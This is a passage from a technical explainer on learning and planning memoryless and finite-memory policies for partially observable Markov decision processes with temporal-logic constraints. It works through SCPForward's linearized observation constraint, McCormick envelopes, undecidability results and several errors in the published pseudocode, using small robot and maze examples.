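A robot that sees its state can use a different mix of actions in every cell, but the Maze robot with a memoryless policy must use the same mix in all six look-alike cells. The flow constraints don't enforce this, so the program needs another equation.

### The observation constraint

Write $\sigma(\alpha|z)$ for the probability of action $\alpha$ after reading $z$. Djeumou and colleagues require, for every state and action,

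$$\nu(s,\alpha) = \mu(s) \sum_{z} \mathcal{O}(z|s)\,\sigma(\alpha|z).$$

The sum is the probability that the agent takes $\alpha$ when it is in $s$, because it gets reading $z$ with probability $\mathcal{O}(z|s)$ and then chooses $\alpha$ with probability $\sigma(\alpha|z)$. In the Maze, each cell has only one reading, so the sum has a single nonzero term, and the ratio $\nu(s,\alpha)/\mu(s)$ is the same in all cells with the same reading.

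Together, this equation and the flow constraints describe the memoryless policies exactly. Djeumou and colleagues impose the equation on both the discounted and undiscounted counts with the same $\sigma$, so both sets of counts come from the same policy.

The difficulty is that the equation multiplies two unknowns, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Such an equation is called bilinear because it becomes linear once either factor is known. Its solutions do not form a convex set, but linear programming requires one, meaning that every point between two permitted points must also be permitted. For example, $(x,y,w) = (0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ both satisfy $w = xy$, but the point halfway between them does not, because there $w = 0.5$ and $xy = 0.25$. Djeumou and colleagues attribute all the nonconvexity of their fixed-reward problem to this constraint.

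### The two routes with the ground hidden

Return to the robot that chooses between a short and a long route, and suppose it can no longer see whether the ground is dry or wet. It has to take the short route with a single probability $x$ on both. The robot makes only one decision, so the counts $\mu(\text{dry}) = \mu(\text{wet}) = 0.5$ come from the starting distribution and do not depend on the policy. The observation constraint reduces to

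$$\nu(\text{dry},\text{short}) = 0.5\,x, \qquad \nu(\text{wet},\text{short}) = 0.5\,x,$$

which is linear. The short route now succeeds with probability 0.8 and the long one with 0.98, so the satisfaction probability is $0.98 - 0.18x$. This is at least 0.9 as long as $x \le 4/9$. The reward is $4 + 6x$, so the best choice is $x = 4/9$, with a reward of about 6.67.

Without the observation constraint, the program is the same as the one for visible ground and has an optimal value of 8.42. Its solution always takes the short route on dry ground and takes it with probability 9/19 on wet ground. The robot cannot carry out this solution because it cannot tell dry ground from wet. Averaging the two probabilities gives $x \approx 0.737$, a policy the robot can carry out. This policy still earns 8.42, because the reward depends only on the route, but its satisfaction probability is only 0.847. Averaging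 shifts some use of the short route from dry ground, where it always succeeds, to wet ground.

A relaxation is a program with a constraint removed. It permits everything the original permits and possibly more, so its optimum is an upper bound on the original's. This means no policy that follows the rule without seeing the ground can earn more than 8.42. A robot that sees the ground can succeed with probability at most 0.99, so a robot that does not see it cannot meet a threshold of 0.995. But a threshold that is feasible in the relaxed program may still be impossible without seeing the ground. For example, the relaxed program permits a threshold of 0.985, but a robot that cannot see the ground can reach only 0.98.

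The observation constraint stops being linear once an earlier choice affects which hidden state the robot is in. Suppose the robot first enters by a north gate, behind which the ground is wet with probability 0.2, or by a south gate, where the probability is 0.5. If it picks the north gate with probability $y$ and does not remember which gate it took, then $\mu(\text{wet}) = 0.5 - 0.3y$ without discounting, and

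$$\nu(\text{wet},\text{short}) = (0.5 - 0.3y)\,x .$$

This contains the product $xy$. In a problem with many steps, nearly every count depends on the policy in this way.

### What no algorithm can decide

A policy with unlimited memory could do better than a memoryless one, but in general no algorithm can compute the best such policy. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) studies agents that act over an infinite or indefinite time with only probabilistic information about the state. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether a good enough policy exists. The result covers total reward with and without discounting, average reward, and the avoidance of certain states, which the Maze rule requires.

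The undecidability results cover approximate answers only when the objective is undiscounted. Discounting makes approximation possible in principle. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards no larger than 1, everything after the first 88 steps totals less than 0.001, so a finite but enormous search over 88-step plans comes close to the best total. A satisfaction probability is undiscounted, so this argument does not apply to the threshold $\lambda$.

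Undecidability is a statement about the whole class of problems, and particular members, such as the Maze with its three-state controller, can be easy.

Questions about probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 might seem more promising, since a graph search answers them when the state is visible. Baier, Bertrand and Größer, in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (2008), showed that some of them are undecidable too. Given a POMDP and a set of states $F$, they asked whether some observation-based policy achieves each of the following:

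| Requirement | With probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| visit $F$ infinitely often | above 0 | undecidable |
| eventually stay in $F$ forever | 1 | undecidable |
| visit $F$ infinitely often | 1 | decidable in exponential time |
| reach $F$ at least once | 1 | decidable in exponential time |

One of their small automata shows what goes wrong. It works like a machine that has to load before each run and whose operator can observe nothing about its state. Each step of waiting completes the loading with probability 1/2. Pressing "start" on a loaded machine performs a run and begins the next loading, but pressing it before loading finishes breaks the machine permanently.

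Suppose the operator waits $i+4$ steps before run number $i$. That run breaks the machine with probability at most $2^{-(i+4)}$. Over all runs these probabilities add up to at most 1/16, so the machine keeps running forever with probability at least 15/16, or about 0.94. This policy needs unlimited memory because the waits keep growing. With finite memory, each new run has at least some fixed chance of breaking the machine, so with probability 1 the operator eventually breaks it or stops using it. Finite memory therefore lowers the best satisfaction probability from arbitrarily close to 1 to exactly 0.

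The exact transition probabilities also matter. Baier, Bertrand and Größer study a schedule with two waits of one step, four of two steps, eight of three steps, and so on. They prove that this schedule has a positive chance of lasting forever if a step of waiting leaves the loading unfinished with probability below 1/2, and no chance otherwise. A graph search cannot distinguish the two cases, because both have the same possible transitions.

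The decidable cases depend only on which states the agent might be in, not on how likely each one is. There are finitely many sets of states, so an algorithm can search through them. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) conclude in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* that satisfaction with probability 1 is the only property that can be certified for general LTL rules in POMDPs, and they build a planning method on it.

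### Target sets under partial observability

Zhou and colleagues also give an example relevant to the target set $\mathcal{T}$. The rule is to visit $s_2$ or $s_3$ infinitely often. An agent that can see the state can satisfy the rule inside the end component $\{s_0, s_3\}$ by taking action $c$ in $s_0$ and action $a$ in $s_3$. But the two states produce the same observation, and taking $c$ in $s_3$ leads to a state the agent cannot leave. An agent that knows only that it is in one of the two states cannot satisfy the rule with probability 1, although a graph search that assumes the state is visible marks both as targets.

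Djeumou and colleagues find $\mathcal{T}$ with "standard graph-based algorithms" on the product of the POMDP and the automaton. For a rule about behavior that goes on forever, the sum of $\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}$ over $\mathcal{T}$ can exceed the true satisfaction probability if the search ignores the observations. Co-safe rules and caps on arrivals in bad cells avoid this problem because nothing the agent does after arriving can change the outcome.

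A policy on a visible model can use the automaton state as memory, but when the model's state is hidden, the automaton state may be hidden too. Under the rule "visit $a$ and then $b$", the robot learns that it has visited $a$ only if its readings show this. Otherwise it has to keep its own record, which may be wrong.

### Controllers with a fixed amount of memory

The usual retreat, which Djeumou and colleagues also take, is to fix the number of memory states and look for a memoryless policy on a larger model. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, spell out how to build such a model. For $k$ memory states, it consists of $k$ copies of the POMDP:

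- A state of the larger model is a pair $(s,n)$ of an original state and a memory state.
- An action is a pair $(\alpha,n')$, which means "take $\alpha$ and switch to memory state $n'$".
- The reading in $(s,n)$ consists of the original reading and $n$, so the agent always knows its own memory.

The original part of the state moves as before, and the memory part moves to the chosen $n'$. Junges and colleagues prove that memoryless policies on this model produce the same set of Markov chains as controllers with $k$ memory states on the original. The construction assumes that the memory update uses the reading from before the move. If the update uses the reading from after the move, the model needs an extra intermediate state after every action.

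The larger model grows quickly. Assuming that four moves are available in every cell, the Maze as drawn gives:

| Memory states | States | Readings | Actions | Observation constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 56 |
| 3 | 42 | 21 | 12 | 504 |
| 10 | 140 | 70 | 40 | 5,600 |

Each state-action pair has one observation constraint, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the memory size. In experiments on typical benchmarks, Junges and colleagues found that a small amount of memory was often enough.

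With the memory fixed, the problem is decidable but still hard. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, showed that finding the best action probabilities for a discounted cost is NP-hard even for a "blind" controller, which has no memory, gets no readings and chooses among its actions with the same probabilities at every step.

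Their proof starts from a network in which every node has three neighbors and asks for the largest set of nodes with no two adjacent, a known NP-complete problem. They build a decision process whose states and actions are both the nodes of the network. Choosing node $a$ moves the agent to $a$, wherever it was before. The agent pays a cost whenever it chooses the node it is on or a neighbor of it. Up to a constant, the expected cost of a controller with probabilities $\pi$ is

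$$\sum_{a}\pi_a^2 + \sum_{a,b\ \text{adjacent}} \pi_a \pi_b ,$$

where the second sum includes each adjacent pair in both orders. An agent that spreads its choices evenly over $m$ nodes, no two of them adjacent, pays $m \times (1/m)^2 = 1/m$. By a theorem from 1965, no other choice of probabilities beats the best $m$. The lowest achievable cost therefore reveals the size of the largest such set.

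Randomization makes this hard. A deterministic blind controller repeats a single action, so an algorithm can try each one. Vlassis and colleagues also prove that the problem with randomization is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given number, so showing that it belongs to NP would resolve long-standing open questions. Their best upper limit is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long running time. Junges and colleagues state the same limits for finding a memoryless policy that meets a threshold on reaching a goal while avoiding bad states.

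Square roots turn up even in the Maze. For a robot that starts in s6 and goes down with probability $p$ in every corridor cell, the risk of reaching s12 before it gets out at the top is

$$\frac{p^2}{1-p+p^2}.$$

The largest $p$ that keeps this risk at or below 0.1 is $2/(1+\sqrt{37})$, or about 0.282. This number is irrational, but if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has a rational one.

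### Local optima and the amount of memory

These results concern the worst case and the exact optimum. Vlassis and colleagues leave open how hard it is to approximate that optimum. In practice, many methods improve a controller step by step until no small change helps, which gives a local optimum that can be far from the best controller of its size.

Suppose a robot passes two identical doors and has to choose the same side at both. Left twice succeeds with probability 1, right twice with probability 0.8, and a mixture of sides always fails. A memoryless robot that goes left with probability $p$ succeeds with probability

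$$p^2 + 0.8\,(1-p)^2 .$$

This has a local maximum at each end, $p=0$ and $p=1$, and its lowest point at $p \approx 0.44$. A search that starts at $p=0.4$ and always moves uphill ends at $p=0$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it would miss the threshold even though a policy with satisfaction probability 1 exists. A local method's failure to reach $\lambda$ is therefore no evidence that $\lambda$ is out of reach.

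One way to avoid local optima is to consider only deterministic controllers, since there are finitely many of each size. The Maze with three memory states has $12^{21}$ of them, or about $5 \times 10^{22}$, which is too many to try one at a time. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* describes a two-stage search, in which the outer stage chooses a family of controllers and the inner stage explores it efficiently. In experiments, this search was competitive with the best belief-based methods and produced smaller controllers on several models.

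Adding memory can help, but no computable formula bounds how much is needed in general. Suppose the task is to reach a goal without entering a bad state, with probability strictly above $\lambda$. If any policy does this, then some policy exceeds $\lambda$ within a finite number of steps, and that policy needs only finite memory. If a computable formula gave an upper bound on that memory, an algorithm could decide whether such a policy exists by checking every controller up to that size. The results above show that this problem is undecidable, so no such formula exists. A designer can increase the memory until the threshold is met, but failure at every size tried so far does not prove that the next size will fail.

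### McCormick envelopes

Between dropping the observation constraint and solving it exactly, there is a middle course: replace each product of unknowns with linear inequalities that every true product satisfies. For $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, introduce a new unknown $w$ in place of $xy$ and require

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge x + y - 1, \qquad w \le x, \qquad w \le y .$$

Each inequality comes from a product of two nonnegative numbers. For example, $(1-x)(1-y) \ge 0$ gives the second one. These inequalities, called the McCormick envelopes, are a relaxation because they keep every solution of the original program, so the optimum is still a bound.

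The inequalities allow $w$ to differ from $xy$. At $x = y = 0.5$ the product is 0.25, but $w can be anything from 0 to 0.5. No linear inequalities valid for all true products could narrow this interval over the full ranges of $x$ and $y$, because each end lies halfway between two true products. In coordinates $(x,y,w)$, the end $w=0.5$ lies between $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and the end $w=0$ lies between $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Narrower ranges tighten the bounds considerably. If $x$ and $y$ are both restricted to between 0.4 and 0.6, the envelopes confine $w$ at the same point to between 0.24 and 0.26. Branch-and-bound algorithms therefore split the ranges into smaller and smaller pieces. They can find a global optimum this way, but the number of pieces may become enormous.

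The ranges are a problem for the observation constraint. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a discounted count can be as large as 10. If a state has $\mu = 1$ and an action has probability 0.5 there, the true $\nu$ is 0.5, but the envelopes allow any $\nu$ from 0 to 1, which the constraint $0 \le \nu \le \mu$ already implies. Undiscounted counts have no general upper limit, so the designer would have to invent one.

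Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*, apply the envelopes to different products. They aim to maximize the satisfaction probability, with no demonstrations and no separate task reward. They combine the POMDP with a Rabin automaton and a randomized finite-state controller. Fixing the controller gives a Markov chain in which every run ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The satisfaction probability is the probability that this set meets the automaton's condition. Since these sets depend on the controller, the method does not need a target set computed as if the agent could see the state.

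The agent cannot tell when it has entered such a set. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore divide the memory states into two groups, "transient" and "steady", and allow the controller to switch from the first to the second but never back. After the switch, the probability of ever visiting a forbidden state must be zero. Under this constraint, they maximize the discounted number of visits to the states that the rule requires the agent to visit repeatedly. This objective substitutes for the probability of satisfying the rule. They call the criterion conservative because it can exclude good controllers.

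Ahmadi and colleagues use the Poisson equation to compute the probability of visiting a forbidden state. The equation relates long-run averages to the transition probabilities of the chain. Those probabilities depend on the controller, so the equation multiplies controller probabilities by other unknowns, and the envelopes replace these products. One group of unknowns has no natural limits, so Ahmadi and colleagues choose large constants by hand as limits, and they report that this did not noticeably harm the solutions.

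Policy iteration then improves the controller one memory state at a time, holding the others fixed. When it cannot improve any memory state, it has reached a local maximum. It then looks for beliefs at which a new memory state would raise the value, adds a few of these states, and continues. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and keep the current controller.

A solution of the relaxed equations need not satisfy the original ones, so a change that passes the relaxed test could still allow visits to forbidden states. The main loop in the published pseudocode recomputes the reward after each change, but not the probability of such visits. Only the procedure for adding memory states checks that probability, by solving the Poisson equation again.

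The case study uses a grid seven cells long in which a robot moves unreliably and senses its position with noise. In the first task, it has to reach cell 6 and stay there without entering cell 3, which lies between its start and the goal, so it must work out that it is along the far edge before heading for the goal. The search started from a controller that acts at random, and each improvement raised both the expected reward and the probability of reaching the goal within 20 steps. The second task, on a grid of 21 cells, was to keep visiting cells 0 and 6 forever while avoiding cell 3. The search began with three memory states, and the robot visited the required cells more often as the algorithm added memory states. The improvement is clear, but Ahmadi and colleagues compare these controllers only with earlier versions, so their distance from the best possible controller is unknown.

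## The linearized program

McCormick envelopes replace a product of unknowns with inequalities that hold everywhere but may be loose. Djeumou and colleagues instead replace the product with a linear equation that is accurate only near the current policy. They solve the resulting linear program, move to the new policy and linearize again. This routine, SCPForward, is a form of sequential convex programming. It solves the forward problem of finding the best policy for a fixed reward. An outer loop adjusts the reward until the policy's expected return matches that of the demonstrations.

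### The outer loop

The outer loop looks for weights $\theta$ and a policy $\sigma$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\sigma}\ \Big[ H^{\gamma}_{\sigma} + \theta^{\mathsf T}\big(R^{\phi}_{\sigma} - \bar R^{\phi}\big) \Big].$$

Here $R^{\phi}_{\sigma}$ lists the policy's expected discounted total for each feature, and $\bar R^{\phi}$ lists the averages over the demonstrations. The loop starts with a uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. In each round, SCPForward computes a policy for the current weights, starting from the previous policy. The loop then takes a gradient step of size $\eta$:

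$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(R^{\phi}_{\sigma} - \bar R^{\phi}\big).$$

The weight on the exit falls if the Maze robot reaches the exit more often than the expert did, and if the robot enters bad cells more often, the weight on the penalty for those cells rises. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, because SCPForward needs only the current reward for each state and action. The gradient step then uses the network's derivatives.

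Suppose the robot that chooses between a short and a long route without seeing whether the ground is wet has an expert who took the short route in seven of ten demonstrations. The only feature is 1 for the short route, with weight $\theta$, and there is no rule yet. If the robot takes the short route with probability $x$, SCPForward maximizes $\theta x - x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x)$, which gives $x = e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, $x$ is 0.5. A step of size 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.2 and $x$ to 0.55, and further steps lead to $\theta = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$, where $x = 0.7$. Without the entropy term, the best $x$ would be 1 for every positive weight and 0 for every negative one, so no weight would give the expert's 0.7 as the unique solution.

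If the expert took the short route all ten times, no finite weight reproduces the demonstrations. The weight keeps growing and $x$ approaches 1. The printed algorithm has no stopping rule, so the number of rounds then determines how close $x$ gets to 1.

The entropy is "causal" because it measures the randomness of each action given only what has happened so far. Entropy that also conditions on later states can miss this randomness. If left and right lead to different cells, the next cell reveals the action, so the measured entropy is zero however freely the agent chose. Djeumou and colleagues cite a 2008 result that maximizing ordinary entropy is a nonconvex problem even when the state is visible. Their causal entropy, however, conditions on the hidden state rather than the sensor reading, so it includes randomness from sensor errors. Suppose the policy always goes left on one reading and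 right on another, and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The policy is deterministic given the reading, but its causal entropy is about 0.33 per step instead of zero.

The gradient step does not account for the rule. Suppose the two-route robot must succeed with probability at least 0.9, which limits $x$ to at most 4/9, and any shortfall is penalized at 10 per unit, the value in Djeumou and colleagues' experiments. For weights between about −0.22 and 1.58, SCPForward keeps $x$ at exactly 4/9. Because this is below the expert's 0.7, the outer loop keeps raising the weight. Above 1.58, the reward outweighs the penalty, and the loop settles at a weight of about 2.65, where $x = 0.7$ and the satisfaction probability is only 0.854.

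When the state is observable, this holds in general by convex duality. If some policy matches the expert's features, an outer loop run to convergence enforces the match exactly. The penalty for violating the specification then only affects the choice among matching policies, so the learned policy may still violate the specification if the expert does.

### Linearizing the observation constraint

Write $\pi(\alpha|s) = \sum_z \mathcal{O}(z|s)\,\sigma(\alpha|z)$ for the probability that the agent takes $\alpha$ in state $s$. The observation constraint is then $\nu(s,\alpha) = \mu(s)\,\pi(\alpha|s)$. Let a hat mark the values for the current policy, and let $\Delta$ stand for the change from them. Multiplying out gives

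$$\mu\pi = (\hat\mu + \Delta\mu)(\hat\pi + \Delta\pi) = \hat\mu\hat\pi + \hat\mu\,\Delta\pi + \hat\pi\,\Delta\mu + \Delta\mu\,\Delta\pi .$$

The first three terms are linear in the unknowns, because the current values are known numbers. Dropping the last term leaves

$$\nu(s,\alpha) = \hat\mu(s)\,\pi(\alpha|s) + \big(\mu(s)-\hat\mu(s)\big)\,\hat\pi(\alpha|s),$$

so the error is exactly $\Delta\mu\,\Delta\pi$, the product of the two changes.

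For example, suppose a state has a count of 0.5 and the agent goes left there with probability 0.5. If the count rises to 0.6 and the probability to 0.7, the true product is 0.42. The linear formula gives $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.40$, and the error of 0.02 is the product of the two changes, $0.1 \times 0.2$. Halving both changes reduces the error to a quarter, 0.005.

The errors cancel within each state, because the action probabilities add up to one before and after the change. If the only other action in the example is to go right, its probability falls to 0.3. The true count for going right is then 0.18, but the formula gives 0.20. The total of 0.60 is correct, but the formula assigns 0.02 too much of it to going right.

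The linearized equation excludes most true solutions and admits false ones. Unlike the envelopes, it is therefore not a relaxation, and the optimum of the linear program does not bound what a policy can achieve.

### The whole program

Since one policy has to produce both the discounted and the undiscounted counts, the program contains two parallel sets of equations, for every state and action:

$$\begin{array}{ll}
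\textbf{discounted} & \textbf{undiscounted}\\[4pt]
\mu(s) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum\limits_{s',\alpha} \mathcal{P}(s|s',\alpha)\,\nu(s',\alpha) \quad & \mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s) = \mu_0(s) + \sum\limits_{s'\notin\mathcal{T},\,\alpha} \mathcal{P}(s|s',\alpha)\,\nu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s',\alpha)\\[8pt]
\sum_\alpha \nu(s,\alpha) = \mu(s) & \sum_\alpha \nu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s,\alpha) = \mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s)\\[8pt]
\nu + k = \hat\mu\,\pi + (\mu-\hat\mu)\,\hat\pi & \nu^{\mathrm{sp}} + k^{\mathrm{sp}} = \hat\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}\,\pi + (\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}-\hat\mu^{\mathrm{sp}})\,\hat\pi
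\end{array}$$

The last row omits the arguments $(s,\alpha)$. The remaining constraints are

$$\sum_{s\in\mathcal{T}} \mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s) + \Gamma^{\mathrm{sp}} \ge \lambda, \qquad \frac{\hat\sigma(\alpha|z)}{\rho} \le \sigma(\alpha|z) \le \rho\,\hat\sigma(\alpha|z), \qquad \sum_\alpha \sigma(\alpha|z) = 1,$$

and all counts and $\Gamma^{\mathrm{sp}}$ must be nonnegative. The printed program does not list the requirement that probabilities add up to one, but it needs it. Subject to all this, the program maximizes

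$$\sum_{s,\alpha} \mathcal{R}^{\theta}\nu \;+\; \sum_{s,\alpha}\Big[\hat\pi\,\mu - \big(\log\hat\pi + 1\big)\,\nu\Big] \;-\; \beta\sum_{s,\alpha}\big(|k| + |k^{\mathrm{sp}}|\big) \;-\; \beta^{\mathrm{sp}}\,\Gamma^{\mathrm{sp}} .$$

For the Maze as drawn, with four moves and one memory state, this gives 281 unknowns: 70 counts and 56 slack variables in each of the two sets, 28 action probabilities, and $\Gamma^{\mathrm{sp}}$. The absolute values require some extra variables. Djeumou and colleagues use Storm, a probabilistic model checker, to build the product with the controller and find $\mathcal{T}$, and the commercial solver Gurobi to solve the linear programs.

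The second sum in the objective is the linearized entropy, and it simplifies. Adding $\hat\pi\mu$ over the actions of a state gives $\mu$, adding $\nu$ also gives $\mu$, and the two cancel. What remains is

$$-\sum_{s,\alpha} \nu(s,\alpha)\,\log\hat\pi(\alpha|s).$$

The entropy term therefore works like a bonus for taking actions that the current policy seldom takes. The bonus is 2.30 for an action with probability 0.1 and 0.11 for one with probability 0.9. It stays fixed until the next linearization, so a rare action can become too common within one program. For a single choice between two equally likely actions, the linearized entropy is 0.69 for every new policy, although the true entropy falls to 0.33 if the probability of one action rises to 0.9. Because entropy is concave, the linear program never underestimates it. Each subproblem would also be convex with the exact entropy, but it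 would no longer be a linear program.

### The two kinds of slack

The variables $k$ and $k^{\mathrm{sp}}$ let a solution violate the linearized observation constraint. Djeumou and colleagues introduce them because linearized constraints can contradict each other even when the original problem has a solution. They take this device from *Successive Convexification* (Mao, Szmuk and colleagues, 2018), a method for steering vehicles such as drones and landing rockets. Mao and colleagues call such contradictions "artificial infeasibility" and add a "virtual control" to the equations of motion, which acts like an imaginary force that can push the vehicle wherever the constraints require.

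The contradiction can arise there because the method may linearize around a trajectory that violates the original equations. SCPForward always linearizes around a policy with its true counts, which satisfy the linearized equations with $k=0$. The observation constraint therefore can't make the program infeasible, even without the slack $k$. Slack is still useful because it lets the program consider more policies, with a penalty. Suppose a new policy makes each step of a five-step path 30% less likely. The agent then follows the path $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$ times as often as before, but the linearization subtracts 30% of the original count at every step and gives −0.5 times the original. Counts can't be negative, so the program would exclude this policy without slack.

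A solution with $k=0$ satisfies the linearized equation, but its counts may still be wrong. In the earlier example, the linear values 0.40 and 0.20 need no slack, while the true counts 0.42 and 0.18 need $k=-0.02$ for left and $k=+0.02$ for right.

Those two numbers also reveal a mistake in the printed objective, which charges $\beta\sum k$ and not $\beta\sum|k|$. Add the linearized equation over the actions of one state. The probabilities $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ each add up to one, and the counts $\nu$ add up to $\mu$, so

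$$\sum_\alpha k(s,\alpha) = \hat\mu(s) + \big(\mu(s) - \hat\mu(s)\big) - \mu(s) = 0 .$$

The printed penalty is therefore zero for every solution. Since $k$ can take any value without penalty, the observation constraint no longer restricts the counts. The policy $\sigma$ otherwise appears only in its own limits, so the solution would combine the best counts for a robot that sees its state with an arbitrary $\sigma$. Dropping the requirement that probabilities add up to one does not help, because shrinking all the probabilities together would then improve the objective. The formula works with absolute values, as in Mao and colleagues' penalty, and it stays linear if each $k$ is written as the difference of two nonnegative variables and the objective penalizes both. The experiments found good policies, which suggests that their program used something of this kind.

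The other slack variable, $\Gamma^{\mathrm{sp}}$, measures how far the satisfaction probability falls below $\lambda$. Without it, a linear program can have no solution even when some policy meets the threshold. For example, a uniform policy for a Maze robot that starts in s6 goes up and down equally often and succeeds with probability 2/3. If the first step may change each action probability by at most 1%, the success probability can reach only about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.9, the first linear program would have no solution without the slack, although a different mix of moves meets the threshold. If no policy can reach $\lambda$, the slack stays positive to the end, and the routine returns a policy that falls short.

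For a rule like the Maze's, the cap on failures takes the same slack: $\sum_{s\in\text{bad}}\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s) - \Gamma^{\mathrm{sp}} \le 1-\lambda$.

Djeumou and colleagues set $\beta = 1000$ and $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}} = 10$. $\beta$ must be large because $k^{\mathrm{sp}}$ lets the program appear to meet the threshold by shifting undiscounted counts toward safe actions that the policy does not take. The choice of $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ depends on how much reward one is willing to give up for a unit of safety.

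### The trust region

A linearized program can be badly inaccurate far from the current policy. Mao and colleagues give the example of minimizing $x_2$ subject to $x_2 = x_1^2$, whose solution is zero. Linearizing at $x_1 = 1$ replaces the parabola with the line $x_2 = 2x_1 - 1$, on which $x_2$ has no minimum. A trust region prevents this by keeping the next solution close to the current one.

In SCPForward, the region is the range from $\hat\sigma/\rho$ to $\rho\hat\sigma$ for each action probability. $\rho$ starts at 1.01, so a probability of 0.5 can move anywhere between about 0.495 and 0.505. The region limits the policy but not the counts, and small changes in the policy compound over a long run. If every action on a path of 100 steps becomes 1% more likely, the agent follows the path $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ times as often, but the linearized equations give a factor of 2.

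The range is multiplicative, so if an action's probability is zero, both ends of its range are zero and the action can never return. The policy starts uniform, so every probability is positive at first, and dividing a positive number by $\rho$ never gives zero. The policy can therefore approach a deterministic one but never reach it. An action that becomes very unlikely early on can recover only by a factor of $\rho$ per step. The entropy bonus helps it recover, because the bonus grows as the probability falls and reaches 13.8 at one in a million. But a solver that rounds such a probability down to zero would remove the action permanently.

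The printed algorithm multiplies $\rho$ by 1.5 after each accepted step and divides it by 1.5 after each rejected one. This fails once rejections outnumber acceptances. If the first step is rejected, $\rho$ becomes 0.67, and each probability has to be at least 1.49 times and at most 0.67 times its current value. No policy meets these limits, and there is no slack on them. The loop ends only when $\rho$ has fallen to 0.0001, so it cannot finish without reaching values that make the program infeasible. One repair that fits the published settings is to replace $\rho$ in the limits with $1+\delta$ and let $\delta$ shrink from 0.01 to 0.0001, which takes twelve rejections in a row.

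The pseudocode also accepts a policy that is equally good as the current one and then enlarges the region, whereas the text requires an improvement. If the linear program keeps returning the current policy, the loop as printed never ends.

### The verification step

The linear program returns a policy $\tilde\sigma$ together with counts that may not belong to it. SCPForward discards these counts and computes the true ones. With the policy fixed, the action probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are known numbers, so the flow constraint

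$$\mu(s) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_\alpha \mathcal{P}(s|s',\alpha)\,\tilde\pi(\alpha|s')\,\mu(s')$$

is a system of linear equations in $\mu$ with exactly one solution. (The 2021 version leaves out $\gamma$ here, and both versions print the reading of the state the agent enters where the one it leaves is needed.) The counts $\tilde\nu$ then follow by multiplying $\tilde\mu$ by $\tilde\pi$. A second system, without discounting, gives the true satisfaction probability. It has a finite solution only if the agent cannot get stuck outside the target set, and neither slack variable appears in it.

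SCPForward next computes the realized objective:

$$C(\tilde\sigma,\theta) = -\sum_{s,\alpha}\tilde\nu\log\frac{\tilde\nu}{\tilde\mu} + \sum_{s,\alpha}\mathcal{R}^\theta\tilde\nu + \min\Big\{0,\ \Big(\sum_{s\in\mathcal{T}}\tilde\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s) - \lambda\Big)\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}\Big\}.$$

The last term penalizes any shortfall below the threshold but does not reward exceeding it. If the new value is at least as high as the old one, the routine moves to the new policy and enlarges the trust region. Otherwise it keeps the old policy and tries again with a smaller region.

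The robot with two gates shows one such step. It again picks the north gate, behind which the ground is less often wet, with probability $y$ and the short route with probability $x$. Suppose the north gate now costs a toll of 3.5. The expected reward is then $4 + 6x - 3.5y$, and the satisfaction probability is

$$0.98 - 0.18x + 0.12xy .$$

Leave out the entropy, set $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}} = 100$, and start at $x = y = 0.5$ with a trust region of $\rho = 1.5$. Both probabilities may then move to anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. The linearized product is $0.5x + 0.5y - 0.25$, which turns the threshold into $0.12x - 0.06y \le 0.05$. The best solution uses the cheaper south gate as often as the trust region allows:

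| | $x$ | $y$ | satisfaction | reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current policy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.920 | 5.25 |
| linear program's solution | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.900 | 6.33 |
| after verification | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.898 | 6.33 |

The slack is zero because the program's counts meet the threshold exactly. The true satisfaction probability is about 0.0017 below the threshold, which adds a penalty of 0.17 and makes the realized objective 6.17. SCPForward accepts the policy because this is higher than 5.25.

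Djeumou and colleagues call their solutions "sound". The counts are exactly the policy's own, so the computed satisfaction probability is correct for the given model and target set. However, a sound solution need not satisfy the rule with probability $\lambda$. They write that the verification step ensures this, but the test only subtracts a penalty, and the accepted policy in the example misses the threshold. A user can still read off the shortfall and reject the policy.

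Verification also prevents errors from accumulating, because each program is linearized around a real policy rather than around the false counts, which no policy produces. The two-gate robot's next step, with the same trust region, corrects the last one by moving to $x \approx 0.516$ and $y \approx 0.222$, where the true satisfaction probability is 0.901.

### What is known about convergence

For fixed weights, the acceptance test ensures that the realized objective never falls, and discounting keeps it bounded above, so its values converge. This does not imply that the policy converges or that the final policy is good.

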